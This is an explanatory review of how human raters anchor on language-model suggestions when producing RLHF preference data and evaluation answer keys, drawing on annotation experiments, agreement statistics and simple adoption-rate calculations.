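# Human raters anchoring on model outputs in AI-assisted labeling and evaluation

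## How human ratings are used, and where raters see model output

Companies and researchers who build AI language models use human judgments of text to train and score them. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, sort posts into hateful and harmless, or check figures that a program has pulled from a report. Increasingly, they see a model's answer before giving their own. People tend to settle near the first value they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so a label recorded as a person's judgment may partly reflect the model's answer. How much harm this does depends on what the label is used for.

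### Ratings as training feedback

A language model begins as a predictor of text: from a very large body of writing it learns which words tend to follow which. That makes it fluent, but it will reproduce the rude and false things people write as readily as the useful ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of pushing it towards answers people want. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps:

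1. People rank several answers to the same request by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several people ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on these rankings, until it can give any answer a score that predicts how people would have ranked it.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

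After the second step, the reward model replaces the human raters. If the raters tended to favour a certain kind of answer, the reward model's predictions will reflect that tendency.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how much a few dozen people's choices can influence a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked the models' answers, four to nine at a time. The rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. In the last step, a reward model trained on these rankings scored answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors then preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

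Developers ask raters to compare two answers because people find this much easier than writing an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. In its running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer. The training record contains the two answers and the rater's preference, and a statistical formula turns many such preferences into scores. The record is the same whether the rater knew the answer, looked it up, liked the careful tone, or accepted a tool's answer without checking it.

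### Ratings as an answer key

Measuring a model's accuracy requires an answer key, which researchers call the "gold standard" or "ground truth", and for many tasks people have to write it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to studying the records that AI systems produce, recommends using a program or one careful person for objective questions, such as whether a piece of software ran. For subjective questions, such as whether a reply is harmful, it recommends several raters, because they will often disagree. In a common method, which *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used for its unassisted baseline, five people label each passage independently, and a label enters the key if at least three of them chose it.

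Answer keys vary in quality. *SynthAVE* (2026), which presents a machine-labeled dataset for online shopping, distinguishes gold labels, which experts have checked and settled by hand, from silver labels, which rest on consensus or a very reliable automatic procedure, and bronze labels, which come from rough rules or weak models. It classes its own labels as silver, with an estimated error rate of 2.1%. Even a small error rate in a key can change which of two models scores higher, so *SynthAVE* advises readers to treat gaps of a couple of points as unresolved.

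An answer key described as "human" can also contain many labels produced by a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of one such case. Senior engineers scored the code in 15 directories, and a strong model was tuned until it came within 0.3 points of their scores on average. The model then labeled the remaining 39 directories, so for most of the benchmark, a high score means agreement with another model. The rest of the paper argues against this practice, but it was accepted here because the alternative was to have no benchmark.

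The two uses overlap. Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by how often their own contractors preferred the new model's answers, so the same group supplied both the training data and the evaluation, though a separate group that had produced no training data gave similar verdicts. Coyne notes that developers may also check raters against the developers' own gold labels. If a model helped write those labels, a rater who goes along with the model will pass the check more easily than one who does not.

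### The answer under judgment, and advice about it

Raters have to read the model output they are judging, but they don't need AI advice on how to judge it. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. Some raters also had an AI assistant that could show search results, quotations from sources, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers could switch off any of these features and raters could still do the task.

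The same text can be either what raters judge or advice they use while working. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of computer code. In one task, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each. In another, the contractors wrote critiques themselves, and some started with CriticGPT's critique already on the page as advice.

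A polished wrong answer can fool a rater even when no AI assistant is involved. Hiding the answer can't fix this weakness of human feedback, because the rater has to see it to judge it. An assistant's advice, however, can be omitted or delayed until the rater has made a first judgment. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels remarks in several languages by attributes of the speaker, annotators made a first judgment before seeing the model's. The model's output was still useful afterward, when it labeled the speaker of an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as "vegetarian", which the annotators had overlooked.

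Advice reaches raters in four ways:

- A pre-filled label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen read: "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?"
- A draft to edit. McAleese and colleagues' contractors could keep, reword or delete the comments CriticGPT had put on their page, or add others. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them. They added their own less often.
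- A critique or verdict on an answer. A rater looking at code that should block access to files outside one folder also reads a model's note that a user could get round the check with a similarly named folder. A verdict is blunter: the assistant marks a sentence "Inaccurate" and adds how confident it is.
- A chatbot the rater consults unasked. Someone who has to choose between two long answers might paste both into a chatbot in another browser tab and ask which is better.

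Model output shown through the same route can influence raters weakly or strongly. Schroeder and colleagues printed suggested tags under a passage for some raters and highlighted those tags in the form for others. Project designers can choose between such versions and record which one each rater saw, but they have no such record when a paid rater privately consults a chatbot.

### Why projects show raters model output

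Cost is one reason raters are shown model output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A team that can't afford human ratings for everything but still wants people involved will be tempted to have a model make the first judgments and pay people to check them.

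Checking a model's output should also be faster than starting from nothing. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of around fifty minutes to review one piece of code, and Beck and colleagues describe labeling jobs that shrink from weeks to days when an AI system does the first pass. But raters in Schroeder and colleagues' main dataset took longer with suggestions, spending between 66 and 91 seconds per passage compared with about 54 seconds without them. Raters who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about their quality, which may explain some of the difference.

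In AI safety, the main reason for showing raters model output is that some work is too difficult for people to check well on their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that drafts contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but if a second AI system points to a possible flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether it is real. People already have similar difficulty with smaller tasks. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and still sometimes lacked the knowledge a review required. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI system working alone rated 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for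 the average unassisted person.

Given numbers like these, it is hard to insist that raters work unaided. But the raters who most need advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

### Anchoring, automation bias, agreement and independence

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a value seen beforehand, and it can happen even if the rater has no faith in the source. A rater who would have given an answer 3 out of 7, but gives it 5 after seeing a suggested 6, has anchored. Schroeder and colleagues trace anchoring to a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. A rater who clicks "correct" on the emissions figure without looking at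 the table, assuming the computer has read it, shows automation bias. It is usually impossible to tell from the finished label alone which of the two affected the rater. One way to distinguish them is to vary what raters know about the source. Schroeder and colleagues did this by telling only some of their raters that the tags came from AI.

Inter-rater agreement measures how often people give the same label to the same item. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two of them would differ on more than a quarter of comparisons, which leaves plenty of room for a suggestion to tip the choice. Because people also agree by luck, researchers often report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

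$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two raters who each call half of all items harmful would agree on half of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement figures depend heavily on how a project produces them. For *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that remember past conversations, two people labeled each item without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.565 at first, and 0.851 on the 161 items left after the project dropped those the two could not settle. *TWIST* reports both figures and warns that the higher one describes a filtered set.

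Model suggestions can raise agreement among raters without making anyone more accurate. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when several raters have seen the same suggestions. Suppose three people each mislabel 20% of items, independently of one another. Their majority vote is wrong on about 10% of items. If all three instead copy a model that is wrong on 20%, they agree perfectly, but their majority vote is wrong on 20%.

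Even without AI help, raters make some of the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues had between five and six ratings per sentence, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five raters with unrelated mistakes would have reached about 90%. The difference is presumably because some sentences are hard for everybody.

A person's judgment is independent of a model's if they form it without seeing the model's answer, so that their errors don't follow the model's. Such a judgment can be useful even if it is no better than the model's. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI system was least confident, the system was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. If the people had copied the system,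 accuracy would have stayed at 87.7%. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but is biased. A human label copied from a model therefore has the model's bias but still costs as much as any other human label.

Copying and checking can produce the same record, because a rater who studies the table and agrees with the AI system clicks the same button as one who never looked. Beck and colleagues could separate good approvals from bad ones because they had planted errors among the suggestions and had expert answers for every table. This let them count undercorrection, where a rater accepts a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection, where a rater rejects a right one. A project that hires raters to produce the reference answers has no such answers to check their work against.

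How much a person adds by approving a model's answer depends partly on why they were asked. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own views to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. In the first role, automatic approval does little harm if the designers would have given the model's answer themselves. In the second, an approval the rater would have given to any suggestion is worthless as evidence, and in the third, it substitutes the model's preference for the public's. The natural way to measure what the rater added is to compare the approved answer with a blind label, which is what the same person, or someone like them, would have written without seeing a suggestion.

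## Why a displayed answer changes the rater's own

A comparison with labels made without seeing the model's suggestion can show that the suggestion changed raters' answers, but not why. Raters may have started from the suggested value and stopped adjusting too soon. They may have wanted to save effort, or trusted the model over the evidence on the screen. They may also have followed the model because it was more likely to be right than they were, which is hardly a bias.

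### Starting from someone else's number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained that anchoring occurs because people start from an initial value and don't adjust it far enough when making their own estimate. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in a group whose wheel stopped at 65. The participants had no reason to think the number was related to the correct answer, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

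People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. A rater who doesn't see the model's answer can therefore still anchor on their own starting point, but there is no reason for the resulting errors to match the model's.

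If people stop adjusting because adjusting takes work, giving them more time should lead them to adjust further. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with 47 crowdworkers, who predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about them, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 more in which they also saw an AI system's prediction. For eight of these, the researchers picked cases of medium difficulty, which a practised participant could plausibly get right, and reversed the AI's correct prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the remaining cases, they rejected about 10% of predictions however long they had. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the effect of time only just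 excludes zero.

### Checking work with the answer in view

Survey organizations had a similar problem without any AI model. Their coders sort written answers into categories, and a second coder often checks the first one's choice with that choice in view, which survey researchers call dependent verification. In independent verification, the second coder works without seeing the first result. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports from its own experiments that second coders who could see the first result missed at least half of the errors. Workers who checked a list of housing units against the actual neighbourhood added only 81% of the units missing from the list. Independent verification reduces the problem, but it costs more, is harder to run, and produces errors of its own.

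Lyberg and colleagues trace the missed errors to four habits of mind, which Beck and colleagues restate for AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort, and accepting an answer usually takes less of it than working one out.
- They use rules of thumb. Someone who found the first few suggestions correct may stop looking closely at the rest.
- Liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning about what it produced.
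- They expect a system to behave logically, so they don't look for errors that follow no pattern.

The last habit may matter a lot with language models, which can copy nine figures correctly and invent the tenth. It is also the hardest to test, because an experimenter can't easily observe what a rater expects of a system. Beck and colleagues designed experiments to test the other three habits but not this one.

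### When following the model makes sense

Unlike a wheel of fortune, a decent model's suggestion carries information about the question, so a rater who disregarded it would be ignoring useful evidence. To show that raters are biased, a study therefore has to show that they move further towards the suggestion than they should, not just that they move towards it.

Rastogi and colleagues give a way to write this down for a choice between two labels, 1 and 0. Let $D$ be what the rater can see about the item and $f$ the model's output. The rater's odds in favour of label 1 are then

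$$\frac{P(1\mid D,f)}{P(0\mid D,f)}=\left(\frac{P(D\mid 1)}{P(D\mid 0)}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P(f\mid 1)}{P(f\mid 0)}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The three brackets hold the rater's own evidence, the evidence from the model, and what the rater believed beforehand. If all three exponents equal 1 and the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's own misreadings, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as $\beta > 1$, meaning the rater gives the model's answer too much weight.

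Suppose the two labels are equally common and the model is right 88% of the time. Its suggestion multiplies the odds in favour of its label by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. A rater whose own reading makes them 75% sure that the suggestion is wrong (odds of 3 to 1 against it) should still accept it, because the combined odds favour it by about 2.4 to 1. A rater whose own reading gives odds of 10 to 1 against the suggestion should reject it. Although no one observes the exponents directly in practice, $\beta = 2$ would lead this second rater to accept the suggestion anyway, because squaring the factor of 7.3 puts the combined odds at more than 5 to 1 in its favour.

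Insufficient adjustment can also be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time, according to work by Falk Lieder and colleagues that Rastogi and colleagues cite. A rater paid a fixed sum per item may well be better off giving a slightly worse answer in half the time, even if that makes the dataset less accurate.

To tell bias from sensible deference, a researcher needs correct answers, labels made without seeing the suggestions for the same items, and suggestions whose reliability varies in ways the raters can learn. Sensible raters would follow a reliable source more than an unreliable one, hold out when their own evidence is strong, and end up at least as accurate as they were alone. They would still make some errors they would have avoided alone, because they can't know in advance which suggestions are wrong. A few such errors are therefore poor evidence of bias. It would be better evidence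 if raters kept following a source after learning that it is bad at a certain kind of item, or followed it despite evidence strong enough to outweigh its record.

Few experiments meet this standard. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that at least included people working without suggestions. Participants choosing among job candidates on their own showed little bias. When the researchers added simulated AI recommendations with a severe bias, participants followed them around 90% of the time. The bias in the final choices clearly came from the recommendations. Whether participants were unreasonable to follow them depends on what they had reason to believe about the system.

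The same doubt applies to Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. The researchers told participants that the system was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure, but on the 36 test cases its displayed predictions were right only 58.3% of the time. A participant who believed the 85% figure, and thought passing and failing equally likely, should have overruled the system only when more than 85% sure of the opposite answer. The effect of time doesn't resolve the doubt either, since a sensible person with more time will also find more evidence and overrule the system more often.

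### How adoption affects accuracy and missed errors

Some simple arithmetic shows what copying does to a set of labels. Suppose a rater takes the suggestion without judging the item on a share $a$ of items, the adoption rate, and on the rest answers exactly as they would have done alone. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times (\text{model accuracy}) + (1-a)\times(\text{rater accuracy})$$

Suppose a model is right 88% of the time and a rater working alone is right 75% of the time, close to the figures in Jain and colleagues' experiment. If the rater adopts the model's answer on half of the items and judges the rest themselves, their accuracy rises from 75% to 81.5%. But if they would catch 70% of the model's errors working alone, they now catch only 35%.

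| Adoption rate | Accuracy | Model's errors caught | Wrong labels per 1,000 items | Wrong labels shared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 70% | 250 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 81.5% | 35% | 185 | 78 |
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 120 | 120 |

As raters adopt the model's answer more often, the dataset improves, but the raters become less useful as a check on the model. At an adoption rate of 0.5, there are 65 fewer wrong labels per thousand than with no adoption, but more than twice as many wrong labels repeat the model's mistakes. That may be a good trade if the labels will train a spam filter, but it is a poor one if they are meant to show where the model goes wrong.

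The calculation assumes that there are only two possible labels, so that two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer. It leaves out partial anchoring, where a rater moves only some of the way towards the suggestion. It also ignores the ways a suggestion might improve a rater's own judgment, for instance by drawing attention to a detail. Its least realistic assumption is that raters adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often. Rastogi and colleagues use a more general formula, which needs no such assumption:

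$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{agree}\mid\text{model right})\,P(\text{model right}) + \bigl(1-P(\text{agree}\mid\text{model wrong})\bigr)\,P(\text{model wrong})$$

If the rater above adopted 60% of right suggestions but only 20% of wrong ones, accuracy would be about 86% and the catch rate 56%. The average adoption rate would be 55%, slightly higher than before, but the results would be far better. The effect can reverse, making results worse, when the model's errors look more convincing than its correct answers.

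Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, with 479 participants, shows that overall accuracy can hide the loss on cases where the AI system is wrong. They trained the system on seven facts about each student and showed participants three more, so that both could contribute to the answer. The system was right 60% of the time, and participants working alone were right 61.9% of the time. Four other groups saw the system's predictions and scored between 61% and 61.9%. On cases where the system was wrong and had low confidence, unassisted participants were right 61.8% of the time, but the assisted groups were right only 36.2% to 43.8% of the time. The assisted groups made up for this loss by doing better on cases where the system was right. In the simple calculation, a fall from 61.8% to about 37% corresponds to an adoption rate of roughly 0.4.

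Extra time helped much less here than in the first experiment. One assisted group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case, the same as the unassisted participants, and was right on 37.5% of those where the system was wrong. Groups that averaged 17.5 seconds per case were right on about 36%. Another group with 25 seconds also saw a note that the system's confidence was low and reached 43.8%, so the note may explain most of the improvement. Hurrying did not always increase agreement. On high-confidence cases, participants who had ten seconds and no note explaining why agreed with the system 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that this group distrusted the system because it gave them extra time only on cases where it was likely to fail.

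### Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues tested effort, first impressions and trust on a much larger scale, with 2,784 crowdworkers who each checked ten emissions figures. No AI system was involved. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task, and told raters that the figures came from AI. They varied three conditions, each with two versions, which makes eight groups in what researchers call a 2×2×2 design:

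- Effort. Half of the raters who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type the right one. The other half only had to mark it.
- First impressions. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Pay. Half of the raters could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth.

The last seven tables were the same for everyone, with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, and only these counted towards the results. Beck and colleagues measured the two kinds of mistake separately:

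$$\text{undercorrection}=\frac{\text{wrong suggestions accepted}}{\text{all wrong suggestions}}\qquad \text{overcorrection}=\frac{\text{right suggestions rejected}}{\text{all right suggestions}}$$

Accuracy is the share of the seven suggestions that a rater handled correctly. A rater who accepted everything would score 43%, and one who rejected everything would score 57%.

Raters who had to type the right figure marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort-saving account predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for raters' characteristics. In the abstract of their April 2026 article, Beck and colleagues mention the extra accepted errors but not the drop in wrongful rejections, so anyone who reads only the abstract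 would expect accuracy to have fallen. The evidence for the extra accepted errors is also weaker than the evidence for the drop in wrongful rejections. In an earlier analysis of the same data, in Beck's (2025) dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, the requirement on its own had no statistically significant effect on undercorrection (accepting wrong suggestions), but it clearly reduced overcorrection (rejecting right ones). A rater who has to type the right figure must first find it in the table, and probably discovers in some cases that the suggestion was right.

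The first three suggestions made no measurable difference to how raters treated the other seven. This doesn't rule out sensible deference, because nobody told raters that the early suggestions were wrong. Three errors in a row are a good reason to trust a source less, but raters who missed the errors had no such reason. The result would also be the same if raters judged every table afresh, or if their opinions about AI were too firm for three examples to change.

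A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI more accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. In Beck's regression, raters whose liking for AI was at or above the median had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than those below it. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain part of the difference.

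The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how many suggestions are wrong. A sceptic who catches 10 percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast, but wrongly rejects 5 points more of the correct suggestions, would be 3.6 points more accurate when four in seven suggestions are wrong. With a model that is right 88% of the time, the same sceptic would be 3.2 points less accurate, because there are many more correct suggestions to reject. A project that recruited sceptics to improve its labels might get worse ones, though it would still find more of the model's errors.

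Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but in the regression in Beck's dissertation, time spent on the task and one of the comparisons between ethnic groups both had larger coefficients. Compared with the fastest quarter of raters, the other three quarters had little more than half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. That fits Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, but Beck's raters chose their own pace, and careful people may simply take longer.

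The bonus had no consistent effect. It was small, and nine in ten raters could not win it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of larger payments. Still, Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not reduce anchoring either. Beck and colleagues suggest that their raters may already have been trying hard, in which case the difficulty of the task limited their performance.

The kind of error affected how often raters caught it far more than anything the researchers varied. Raters caught 82% of figures with a misspelled number, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, which require, for example, that a figure cover the whole company. For a table from BlackBerry, the suggestion was right, but recognizing this required knowing two different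 ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of raters judged it correctly, and the rest rejected the right answer, which is the opposite of anchoring on it.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% can't show how strongly suggestions influence raters, because nobody knows how many of these errors unassisted people would have made. The adoption-rate calculation gives a rough limit on the influence. Raters accepted 18% of the misspelled figures, so they accepted at most 18% of them without judging them. If that limit held for every table, the same raters judging for themselves would have caught at most 38% of the definition errors, and most of the misses would come from not understanding the rules. However, a rater who doesn't understand a rule has more reason to rely on the suggestion, so adoption may have been much higher on the tables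 with definition errors.

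## How labels converge on the model's suggestions

Unlike the emissions experiment, the one by Schroeder and colleagues included raters who worked without suggestions. The task was also more subjective. Raters identified the themes in passages of conversation, so they could accept a doubtful label without making an obvious mistake.

### A crowd labels conversations about vaccines

The passages came from small-group discussions in New York about community resources and COVID-19 vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook for them, a list of 20 labels such as "Getting back to normal" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotes and proceeded in four steps:

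1. Five people labeled each quote unaided, choosing every label they thought applied, and their majority votes formed the baseline answer key.
2. GPT-4 labeled the same quotes from the same codebook.
3. New raters, again five per quote, did the task with GPT-4's labels in view, either as plain text, as text marked "from AI", or highlighted in the form.
4. The researchers built a new key from each group's majority votes and compared it with GPT-4's labels.

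Each rater took part in only one version. The published paper reports 350 raters and 7,000 annotations, including those from repeats with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

A majority of raters chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on the display. Raters were unanimous on 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and on 38% when the labels were highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them. Llama's suggestions had less effect, with an overlap of 65%.

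Majority voting doesn't filter out this influence and can magnify it. Suppose each of five raters, working independently and without seeing the suggested label, would choose that label 45% of the time. At least three of them would then choose it 41% of the time. If each rater instead accepts the suggestion without judging it 45% of the time, and judges the rest as before, a single rater's rate rises to about 70% and the majority's rises to 83%. This is only a rough estimate because real quotes differ in difficulty, but it shows that raters could have produced the reported overlap without copying most of the suggestions they saw.

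Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each key using F1, a measure that combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the key. Recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\text{labels in both}}{\text{model's labels}+\text{key's labels}}$$

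F1 equals 1 when the two sets of labels match exactly, and it falls when either precision or recall is low. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 was .47 against the key from unaided raters and .79 against the key from raters who had seen its labels as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the key. Berzak and colleagues found a similar effect for grammatical labels in 2016.

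The largest change in meaning was in a rare theme, "Basing decisions on data". Majorities of unaided raters found it in 4 quotes, and majorities of raters who had seen GPT-4's labels found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 on this theme was .36 against the unaided labels and .81 against the assisted ones. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave the label to 18 quotes, including all 4 that the unaided majorities found and 15 of the 19 that the assisted majorities found. A health department would conclude from the unaided labels that residents rarely cited data as a reason for their decision about vaccination, but from the assisted labels that they cited data as often as a wish to get back to normal.

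The raters who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and thought they understood the community's concerns better. They failed simple check questions about as often as the others. Schroeder and colleagues built those questions from cases on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed, so the questions could detect inattention but not a change in how people read ambiguous quotes.

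The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Unaided raters agreed with one another only moderately, and someone considering 20 labels for every quote will probably forget some that apply, so a suggestion may have reminded them. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's (F1 of .62) better than either model's matched the unaided crowd's. Both models may have identified labels that people missed, or they may have applied the codebook in a similar way that differs from how people apply it. Determining which is true would require an answer key from careful experts who had seen neither model's labels.

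The GPT-4 version, from November 2023, and Llama 3.1 are also old and far weaker than today's best models. With better suggestions, raters who defer would be right more often, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot, so the effect could be larger or smaller with current models.

### Experts, and a warning that didn't help

Crowdworkers have little stake in a task and usually no background in it. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested expert analysts instead, adapting the design of a 2024 study by Alexander Choi and colleagues. In Choi's study, experts drew up a list of topics from a set of documents, then assigned the topics to new documents. They did each task with or without a language model's suggestions. Experts assigned topics much faster with suggestions, but those who had seen the model's topics drew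 up different lists from those who had not. The two studies share two authors, so the 2025 study is not an independent replication.

Akter and colleagues gave six analysts 23 improvement plans written by school principals in Missouri. They also added a condition to Choi's design, where they used a notice beside the suggestions to explain anchoring, report that earlier annotators had shown it, and ask analysts to be "extra critical".

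In the first stage, pairs of analysts drew up topic lists. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, 4 of which matched the model's list of 8. The pair with suggestions listed 8, with 3 matches. The warned pair listed 11, with 7 matches, the largest overlap. With only two people per list, chance could easily explain the ranking. All six analysts then met and agreed on 13 topics. Five of these, including attendance, were missing from the model's list, and the group rejected two of the model's topics as too broad. Discussion with colleagues who had not seen the suggestions may have restored topics that the suggestions had led others to omit.

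In the second stage, analysts assigned those 13 topics to paragraphs of new plans, each analyst working under all three conditions on different plans:

| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement among analysts (kappa) | .57 | .71 | .69 |

The warning made almost no difference on average, but the kappa values come from only two pairs of analysts, who reacted in opposite ways. It raised agreement from .72 to .79 in one pair and lowered it from .69 to .59 in the other, below that pair's unaided .65. The analysts also worked through the conditions in the same order, unaided first and warned last, so practice may account for some of the rise in agreement. Practice may also explain why analysts were fastest after the warning, at 90 words per minute compared with 74 unaided, though Akter and colleagues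 suspect this speed was a sign of anchoring.

Reassuringly, analysts in the same study used each of the 13 topics about equally often under every condition, with no statistically significant differences. This is compatible with the rise in agreement, because an analyst can follow the model about which paragraphs mention attendance without changing how many paragraphs get that label. The test was also weak. Unaided analysts found "academic assessments" in about 20% of paragraphs, with a margin of uncertainty so wide that a shift of ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant. On ten of the 13 topics, analysts with suggestions used the topic at a rate between that of unaided analysts and that of the model, which is the pattern partial anchoring would produce.

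Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label one set of texts alone, then correct a language model's labels on a second set. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the annotators also changed how often they used each label and which labels they used together. The unaided round came first here too, but the model's own labels showed no similar shift between the two sets, which makes it less likely that differences in the texts caused the change.

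### Students who kept correcting the model

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known contrary result. The researchers, a different team from the one behind the emissions experiment, asked 21 university students whether tweets supported, opposed or merely commented on the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. Four experts had already labeled 200 tweets. Seven students worked alone, and seven saw suggestions from a small language model trained on the experts' labels. The other seven also saw suggestions, but from a model that kept learning from each student's own answers.

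Each student labeled 140 new tweets and 60 of the experts' tweets, which served as a test. Students working alone matched the experts on 71% of the test tweets, and students with the fixed model's suggestions matched on 91%. Agreement among the students rose from .48 to .78 on a version of kappa for larger groups. The students accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so there was no sign that they grew less careful as they got used to the tool. They often overruled the model when it wrongly labeled a tweet that mentioned "measures" as a comment on policy, such as one about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit.

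The gain in accuracy is real, because the experts had labeled the tweets before the model existed. But the suggestions were right 97% of the time because the test tweets came from the model's training data. On expert-labeled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. By the adoption formula, students who were 71% accurate alone would reach 91% by accepting about three-quarters of the suggestions without judging them. The test shows that people benefit from following excellent suggestions, but it provides little evidence of how they respond to mediocre ones.

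The new tweets are more informative about that. Students must have accepted around 90% of the suggestions on the test tweets, so an overall average of 72% or 73% means they accepted only about 65% on the new tweets. This is close to the model's 68% accuracy on unfamiliar tweets and suggests that students noticed when the suggestions got worse. No expert labeled the new tweets, so it is unknown whether students rejected the right suggestions.

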